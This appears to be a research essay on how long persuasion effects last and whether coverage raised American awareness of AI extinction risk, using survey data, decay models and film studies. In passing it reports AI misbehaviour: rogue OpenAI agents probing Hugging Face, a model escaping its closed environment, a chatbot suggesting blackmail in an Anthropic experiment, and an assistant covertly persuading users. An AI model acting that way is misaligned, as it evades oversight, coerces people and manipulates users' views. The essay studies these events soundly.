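In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue for about nine minutes with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. A month later, 36–42% of the immediate effect remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports a similar result from the 2024 American presidential election, with roughly a third of the effect remaining after a month. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 people took part, and their conversations lasted about six minutes.

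Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the longest follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In September 2026 they questioned 2,782 people who had talked with a chatbot or a human persuader 5 to 10 months earlier. The chatbots' effect on agreement had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

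| Study | What people saw or did | Delay | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coppock and colleagues | Read one op-ed | 10 and 30 days | About 50% |
| Gerber and colleagues | Ads for a governor | 1 week | About none |
| Hill and colleagues | Ads for presidential candidates | 6 weeks | 5–10% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Talked with a chatbot | 1 month | 36–42% |
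| *AI chatbots can persuade voters* | Talked with a chatbot | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Talked with a chatbot | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Talked with a human persuader | 5–10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from none |

These shares are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the chatbots' remaining 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so the share remaining could be from about 3% to 26%, even if the original 12.9 points is exactly right.

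Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to attribute to participants telling researchers what they want to hear (a demand effect). Following up with the Observatory's participants would therefore help researchers check for demand effects as well as measure persistence.

### Why some effects last longer

New information seems to have longer-lasting effects than a reminder, which would explain most of the gap between op-eds and campaign ads. Hill and colleagues describe two ways people form opinions. Some people judge a message as they receive it and store the judgement, which can last after they have forgotten the message. Others form an opinion only when asked, using whatever comes to mind, so a message stops affecting them once they forget it. Hill and colleagues think the second way is more common for political messages in daily life.

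However, the effects of information do not always last. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022), Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood randomly varied which articles about climate change Americans saw, and surveyed them four times. Articles about the science made people's beliefs more accurate, but Porter calls these gains "fleeting" in GW Today's *Study*. Reading articles that cast doubt on the science also removed nearly all of the gains.

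Repetition can keep a short-lived effect going. Hill and colleagues calculated that if one presidential candidate ran two ads a day for six weeks and the other ran one a day, the first would gain about 3 points by election day. Roughly half of that gain would come from the final week's ads and half from the remaining effect of the earlier ones. *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* finds that a campaigning newspaper shaped English attitudes to the European Union over a much longer period.

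But people have to receive the repeated message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an AI assistant was supposed to argue for one side of the universal basic income debate when an opening arose. Of the 1,422 people in the group meant to receive repeated persuasion, only 44% had at least one such conversation, and the average was 1.2 over the eight weeks. The small effect should caution anyone planning a campaign, but it can't show what frequent repetition would do. The researchers planned a second follow-up but did not carry it out.

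Knowing little about AI risk beforehand could make an article's effects last longer or fade faster. Newcomers have more to learn from an article, and new information seems to be the part that lasts. But Hill and colleagues argue that by the end of an election campaign, people who think carefully about politics have usually made up their minds, and those still open to persuasion tend to quickly forget what persuaded them. People who still hadn't connected AI with extinction by late 2026, after months of news about it, could forget what they read just as quickly.

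### Which of these does AI extinction risk resemble?

The op-eds are the closest match to a long article that explains to a newcomer why some scientists fear AI. If the similarity holds, a third to a half of the article's effect on belief might remain after a month. This is a guess, because the climate articles also explained something and their effects faded faster. Readers will also keep encountering experts who disagree about extinction, which is not the case with a flat tax.

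The effect on the open-ended question will probably fade more. People who mentioned AI only because they had been reminded of it may leave it out again once they are thinking about something else.

A short ad seems closer to the Texas campaign, although it can tell people something new and has no party label. Political Science Now's *Interest Groups and TV Ads* reports that the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman expected issue ads to persuade more people than candidate ads because issue ads have no party label, though they acknowledged that the effects might decline.

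### Two patterns of decay

Suppose a video raises people's average estimate of the chance of extinction by 7 points, about as much as the Observatory's first ten items did. In one pattern, the effect halves every week, so that after *t* weeks it is

7 × (1/2)ᵗ

In the other, it falls to half within the first week and stays there.

| Time since watching | Halves every week | Falls to half and stays there |
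|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 7 points | 7 points |
| 1 week | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 weeks | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 12 weeks | 0.002 | 3.5 |

A single follow-up survey a week later could find that half of the effect remained, whether that half was going to last or about to vanish. Researchers need at least one later survey to tell which.

Whether an ad's effect fades completely or partly lasts matters a great deal to a campaign. ControlAI estimates that ads spread evenly would reach each American adult about three times a year. If each ad's effect halved every week, almost none of it would remain when the next ad appeared four months later. If the group targeted only a tenth of adults, each could see an ad about every 12 days. At the same rate of decay, about 30% of each ad's effect would remain when the next one appeared, so the campaign could maintain an effect for as long as it kept running ads. If half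 of each ad's effect were permanent, the effects of even widely spaced ads could gradually add up.

### Why follow-ups are difficult

Some participants don't answer the follow-up surveys. Coppock and colleagues got answers from 84% of people after 10 days and 69% after 30. Dropout causes little bias if similar people leave each group, and they found no clear sign that the op-eds had affected who returned.

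Other studies lose more people from some groups than from others. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), which tested ways of correcting misconceptions, 8% of people who had read a textbook had dropped out after two months, compared with 20% of those who had talked with an AI about something neutral. The people who left had started with beliefs about as strong as those who stayed, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the lesson had affected them as much as it affected those who stayed.

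Uneven dropout can hide forgetting or even look like a growing effect. For example, 35 of 100 viewers might name AI after a video, and 20 of the other 65 might skip the follow-up because the subject bores them. The share naming AI would then rise from 35% to 44% (35 of 80), even if nobody changed their answer.

News coverage makes it particularly hard to measure how long effects last in studies of AI. The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, and the media attention around it, helped to raise awareness. Suppose 35% of viewers and 15% of a control group name AI immediately after a video, and that after a month of alarming headlines the figures are 37% and 30%. The video's effect has fallen from 20 points to 7 because awareness rose much more in the control group. Without a control group, the effect would appear not to have faded at all.

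A smaller effect also requires a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups, when individual answers have a standard deviation of *s* points, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* / *d*)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 95% standard, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. If *s* is 20, as in earlier examples, an effect of 7 points requires about 130 people per group. An effect of 3.5 points requires about 510, because halving *d* quadruples the number needed. If only 69% return, the researchers must start with about 740 per group to end with 510. The Observatory had 50 people for each item.

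Asking the same people repeatedly is also a problem because they may remember their answers or start paying attention to AI news. Coppock and colleagues gave some participants an unrelated experiment during the 10-day survey, partly to keep them from recalling their earlier answers. Researchers could also randomly assign some participants to watch the video and answer no questions until a month later.

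### Should awareness outlast agreement?

It is easier to remember that some scientists fear extinction than to stay convinced that they are right. Dana still remembers the radio item, and hearing LeCun disagree with Hinton would not make her forget that Hinton is worried, but it could easily lower her estimate of the risk. Salience should fade sooner than either the memory or the belief, because it depends on what people have thought about recently.

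That order is plausible but untested, and Hill and colleagues' account gives a reason to expect the reverse order in some people. Someone who forms an opinion while watching a documentary may remember the conclusion that AI is dangerous but forget who said so or why. A year later, she would still be worried but might not recall that any scientist had warned of extinction.

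## Has awareness risen outside experiments, and was media coverage the cause?

The share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of human extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in summer 2026, according to surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory. News coverage probably caused part of this rise, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of the events themselves, party politics or people's own use of AI. The campaign videos whose audience sizes are known can't explain much of the rise, because too few people watched them.

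### Five rounds of the same question

The Observatory asked a new group of Americans on Prolific its open-ended question about three causes of extinction each time. The margins below use the formula for a difference between two groups.

| Round | Named AI | Change since the previous round | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points | ±4 |
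| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points | ±5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 points | ±6 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 points | ±7 |

The rise of 3 points between April 2023 and April 2024 could easily be due to chance. The other three changes are larger than their margins of error, though the first only just. The total rise of 27 points has a margin of error of about 6 points, so sampling error can't explain it.

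The Observatory gives a sample size of 300, but the first two rounds were probably a little larger. Its unrounded figure for December 2022 is 6.9%, but 20 people out of 300 would be 6.7% and 21 would be 7.0%. A sample of 350 fits both that figure (24 people) and the unrounded 12.3% for April 2023 (43 people), and 350 Americans answered the question before seeing a media item in each of the early tests. The table therefore uses 350 for those rounds and 300 for the others. Using 300 throughout would not change which steps exceed their margins.

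In 2023 the Observatory reported the first increase as 178%. The new figure was 178% *of* the old one, so the increase was 78%.

The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now rising faster than in the previous two years, but the data can't yet show this. If the last round took place in August 2026, the share rose by about 1.25 points a month after December 2025, compared with 0.45 points a month over the 20 months before. The difference is 0.8 points a month, with a margin of error of about 1.1. Both rates depend on the December 2025 figure of 24%, which has a margin of error of about 5 points. If the true share that month was 28%, the rates were 0.75 and 0.65, and there was hardly any acceleration.

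### Can paid participants stand for the public?

In December 2025 Otto concluded that awareness was "robustly rising among the general public". The surveys are better evidence that awareness rose than that it rose among the general public, because all participants were English-fluent adults on Prolific and the posts mention no weighting to make them resemble the country's population. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34% figure very meaningful on its own.

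A biased panel can still measure a trend correctly if the bias stays the same and everyone's opinions change by the same amount. The second condition probably doesn't hold here. YouGov, whose samples are designed to resemble the country, asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2026 whether they were concerned about AI ending humanity. The share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Those changes would average out to a 9-point rise in a population split evenly between the two groups, but a 14-point rise in a panel with three liberals for every conservative. Prolific's American users lean liberal, so the Observatory may have overstated the national rise.

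The share of respondents naming AI could also have risen without anyone learning about AI, because the question allows only three answers. In December 2022 many respondents had just lived through a pandemic, and as that memory faded, some may have named AI instead of pandemics. The Observatory could check this by publishing the share who named each of the other dangers in all five rounds.

A probability-based panel, which recruits people at random instead of relying on volunteers, would be a better sample for this purpose. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) used one to survey about 1,300 American adults on AI in February and March 2026, and a similar number in June and July. Repeating an open-ended question about extinction in such a panel would show how much of the rise measured by the Observatory extends beyond Prolific.

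### Questions that name AI give a less steady picture

Concern did not rise steadily on YouGov's prompted question. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% of respondents in a late 2024 YouGov survey were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, a lower share than among either liberals or conservatives in 2023. Unless moderates were far less worried than both groups in 2023, overall concern must have fallen before it rose. The Observatory ran no survey between April 2024 and December 2025, so it would have missed a similar dip.

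General caution about AI hardly changed in this period. In the late 2024 survey, 53% of Americans said they felt "cautious" about advances in AI, and 54% chose the same word in YouGov (2026), conducted between 31 March and 2 April 2026. A general rise in caution is therefore a poor explanation for the increase in the Observatory's figures up to December 2025.

Comparing polls with different wording can also create a false trend. In 2023, YouGov showed Americans nine possible causes of extinction and found that 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In The Argument's poll of voters in mid-2026, 27% said extinction because of AI was likely. The polls differ in their wording and in whom they asked, so the 17-point gap isn't evidence of a change in belief. Treating it as a trend would suggest that belief in the risk collapsed at a time when the share naming AI nearly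 tripled.

The wording of a question can affect how many people report concern. In March 2026, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology", without naming one, would end the human race, and 41% were, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. AI is a technology, so the figures for AI should be no higher. Yet YouGov's 2026 figures for AI are 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. Liberals and conservatives are not quite the same groups as Democrats and Republicans, and opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but part of the gap is probably because "AI" brings to mind a danger that "a technology" does not.

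Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. It tracks two repeated YouGov questions, neither about extinction: whether people fear that automation will take their jobs, and whether they think robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

### September 2026 as a test

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. If news coverage raises concern, polls should have shown an increase in concern soon afterwards.

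Polls that month did find a worried public, with 73% concerned in Quinnipiac University's survey and 63% seeing at least a moderate risk in Politico's. But each was taken only once, after the warnings had begun, so neither can show a rise. YouGov's surveys come closer to testing for one. It reported growing worry in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after a week of warnings. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

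The timing fits the warnings having raised concern, but concern was growing before September. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported in August that Americans had become more worried over the years and that young adults' concern was still climbing, with jobs a major reason. In January, Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other in the past year. If concern had been growing by 1 point a month, two polls six months apart would differ by 6 points even without any resignations or warnings.

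One way to reduce this problem is to use a survey that was already under way when the news broke. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) describes the method. For example, a poll might run from 1 to 20 September, with a resignation on the 10th. If 40% of the 600 people who answered before the resignation were concerned about extinction, compared with 48% of the 600 who answered after it, the difference would be 8 points, with a margin of error of 5.6. Only a few days separate the two groups, so a slow trend couldn't explain much of the difference.

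The method works only if, without the news, people who answer late would have given the same answers as people who answer early. This assumption often fails, because pollsters reach retired people quickly and busy people slowly. Researchers can check whether the two groups are alike in age, politics and education. They can also compare answers to a question that the news should not affect, such as concern about asteroids. If that concern is also 8 points higher in the late group, the group is probably just more anxious in general.

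Even a perfect comparison would estimate the combined effect of everything that happened around that date. The same day The Express Tribune reported Politico's results, it also reported that OpenAI's rogue agents had probed Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, two months before a major hack. A reader who became worried that week could have been reacting to the resignation, the company heads or the hack. To separate these effects, researchers would need the events to fall on different days, with enough interviews in between.

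No poll from October to early December 2026 appears to have repeated any of the extinction questions, so it is unknown whether September's concern lasted. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held this view in an October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between a news agency and a research centre. Blue Rose Research had found 57% saying much the same in January. The 7-point difference could reflect a real rise, or differences in the pollsters' samples and wording. People may also want AI to slow down because they fear for their jobs.

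### Coverage, events or something else?

The Observatory's author suspects that the "rogue AI summer", its media coverage and faster progress in AI all raised awareness in 2026. Some opponents of the campaigners also credit the media effort with a large effect. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for negative consumer sentiment about the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Campaigners and their opponents have opposite reasons to believe that warnings work, but neither side offers evidence that separates the effect of the warnings from other causes.

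The effects of coverage and events are hard to separate, even in principle. Hardly anyone saw an OpenAI model escape its closed environment, so almost everyone who knows about it learned of it from the media or from someone who had. The incident could not have changed public opinion without coverage, but journalists would have had much less to report if it hadn't happened. Funders of campaigns need to know only how much lower awareness would be if journalists had covered the same events but campaigners had spent nothing.

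The Observatory's figures suggest that heavy coverage of a warning is not enough by itself to raise awareness much. The statement on extinction risk made world news at the end of May 2023, yet the share of respondents naming AI rose by only 3 points between April 2023 and April 2024. The share may have jumped in June and fallen back by the following spring, as the effects of campaign ads tend to do. Or the statement may have told people that experts were worried without giving them an incident to remember. Surveys a year apart can't distinguish these explanations.

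Search data could help with the first of them, because it is available daily. Anyone who searches for "AI extinction" must already have come across the idea, so a jump in such searches on the day of the statement, followed by a quick return to normal, would suggest a brief burst of attention. It would still be weak evidence about the public as a whole, since most people who hear a news item never look it up. Other news can also increase searches. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, so either could explain a rise in searches late that month.

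Personal use of AI is another possible cause. YouGov found in 2023 that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Using a capable chatbot might make the danger easier to believe. But people who never used AI were also less concerned about some other dangers, so the users may simply have been younger or more anxious in general.

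AI use also doesn't explain why liberals and conservatives diverged in their concern. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of very liberal Americans had tried AI, compared with 61% of very conservative ones. But only 18% of the very liberal used it regularly, compared with 28% of the very conservative. If regular use were the main cause of concern, conservatives should have become at least as worried as liberals.

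The same split suggests that AI progress is not the whole explanation, because liberals and conservatives have access to the same models. They may have reacted differently because they see different news or trust different people to interpret it. President Trump has dismissed fears of extinction, and his allies include prominent technology investors, so some liberals may now express concern about AI partly because they oppose the administration. If that is the main reason, their worry about extinction should have risen about as much as their worry about other AI harms, but it should have risen more if warnings about extinction persuaded them.

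A Clearer Thinking survey found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI, and its model, which included demographic characteristics, explained only 8% of the variation between people. But the survey combined 16 concerns, including AI's own suffering, so a political divide over extinction alone could disappear in the average. For example, liberals who worry more about discrimination and conservatives who worry more about something else could have similar totals.

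Politics may also affect how people respond to coverage. A news report can raise concern among people who trust the scientist in it and leave others unmoved, so the national average would depend on both the number of reports and who appears in them. In Engagious's focus groups, for example, warnings from company heads convinced liberals more than conservatives.

### How much could single videos have done?

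The best-known examples have millions of views. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports 5.8 million YouTube views for the trailer of *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from AI. The SciShow episode and ControlAI's other widely watched collaboration have 3.4 million between them. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, got 10 million views for one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail.

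Together these have about 19 million views. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so even if each view came from a different American adult, the four items would have reached only 7% of them. The Observatory's early tests suggest that an article or video leads roughly a quarter of participants to name AI when they otherwise would not have. At that rate, the four items would have raised the share of American adults who name AI by just under 2 percentage points, and by less once people began to forget.

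That estimate is generous, because many of the viewers live in other countries, watched more than one of the videos or already knew about the risk, and a trailer explains much less than a long article. There are also many other videos, so the campaign's total effect could be larger. But at the same rate, the 10-point rise between December 2025 and summer 2026 would have required reaching 40% of adults, or more than 100 million people. Television news and newspaper headlines can reach that many, but the sponsored videos with known view counts reached far fewer.

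Campaigners could measure how much their ads raise awareness by choosing at random which cities see them first, as Rick Perry's campaign did in Texas. News about rogue AI would reach every city, so if the share of people naming AI rose more where the ads ran, the ads would be the likely reason. This would work for local advertising but not for a YouTube video that anyone can watch.

### What films about other dangers did

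Researchers have studied the effects of three well-known films about nuclear war and climate change. Nearly 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on 20 November 1983. In *Before and After "The Day After"*, William Adams and colleagues (1986) compared national surveys taken just before and after the broadcast and found that opinions had hardly changed. Most viewers already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible, so they learned little from the film. The result is therefore a better guide to how a documentary about AI would affect the public in, say, 2030, when more people may already know about the risks, than to how one could have affected it in 2022.

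*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) shows a sudden ice age caused by climate change. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (Leiserowitz, 2004) found that 83% of Americans who had seen the film were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. If a tenth of adults saw the film, it would have raised national concern by only about 1 point, even if it caused the whole 11-point difference.

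*Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), a British study of the same film by Thomas Lowe and colleagues, found that viewers came out more worried about climate change but thought extreme events less likely to result from it. They also had trouble telling the science from the fiction. Spartz has recently turned to stories about how a superhuman AI might take over the world, and his viewers could likewise become more anxious while finding the danger less plausible.

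*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), Al Gore's documentary about global warming, had clearer effects. In *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010), Jessica Nolan surveyed people before and after they watched it. Afterward they knew more about global warming, were more concerned about it, and were more willing to reduce greenhouse gases. A follow-up a month later showed that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action.

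*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) measured behaviour instead of survey answers. It compared purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments to cancel out one's own emissions, in areas near a cinema showing *An Inconvenient Truth* and areas further away. In the two months after the film's release, purchases within ten miles of such a cinema rose by 50% relative to those elsewhere. Purchases in the two kinds of area followed similar patterns at other times, which makes the film a likely cause. There was little sign that the new buyers bought offsets again a year later. Researchers could use the same method for *The AI Doc* by asking the open question in towns that showed it and in similar towns that didn't.

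### People who choose to watch

Jacobsen compared places because comparing viewers with non-viewers can be very misleading. Dana's sister, who has read a book about AI risk, would probably see *The AI Doc*, while her father would not. If a pollster later found that the sister was worried and the father wasn't, the film would not be the reason.

If people who already worry about AI are more likely to watch a film about it, viewers can be far more worried than non-viewers even when the film has no effect. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 are already worried about AI. Half of them see the film, as do 5% of the other 900, and nobody changes their mind. The audience then consists of 50 worried people and 45 others, so 53% of viewers are worried. Of the 905 people who didn't see it, only 50 are worried, which is less than 6%. A survey taken afterwards would find viewers more than nine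 times as likely to be worried.

Leiserowitz's 11-point difference could partly have arisen this way, although a disaster film attracts many people who have no interest in its subject. A documentary about AI risk probably has a more selective audience. A video's title can also influence who watches it. Spartz's video about blackmail drew few viewers until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. The new title may have attracted people who like crime stories and had never thought about AI risk, and they could respond differently from his usual subscribers.

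An experiment that assigns people to watch avoids this error, but it measures the average effect on everyone in the sample, including many who would never have clicked on the video. Brian Gaines and James Kuklinski proposed a solution in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection* (2011). Researchers assign one group to watch and another not to, and let a third group choose whether to watch.

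Here is how it might work for a video about AI extinction risk. In the group that doesn't watch, 15% name AI, compared with 35% in the group that has to. In the third group, 20% of people choose to watch, and 17% of the whole group name AI. The third group differs from the first only because a fifth of its members watched, so the effect on people who choose the video is

(0.17 − 0.15) / 0.20 = 0.10

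or 10 points. The third group differs from the second because four-fifths of its members did not watch, so the effect on people who would avoid the video is

(0.35 − 0.17) / 0.80 = 0.225

or 22.5 points. An ordinary experiment would report the average, 20 points, which is twice the effect on the video's real audience. The result could also go the other way, if people who choose the video pay more attention to it. To estimate either effect precisely, researchers would need several thousand participants, because dividing by 0.20 also makes the margin of error five times as large.
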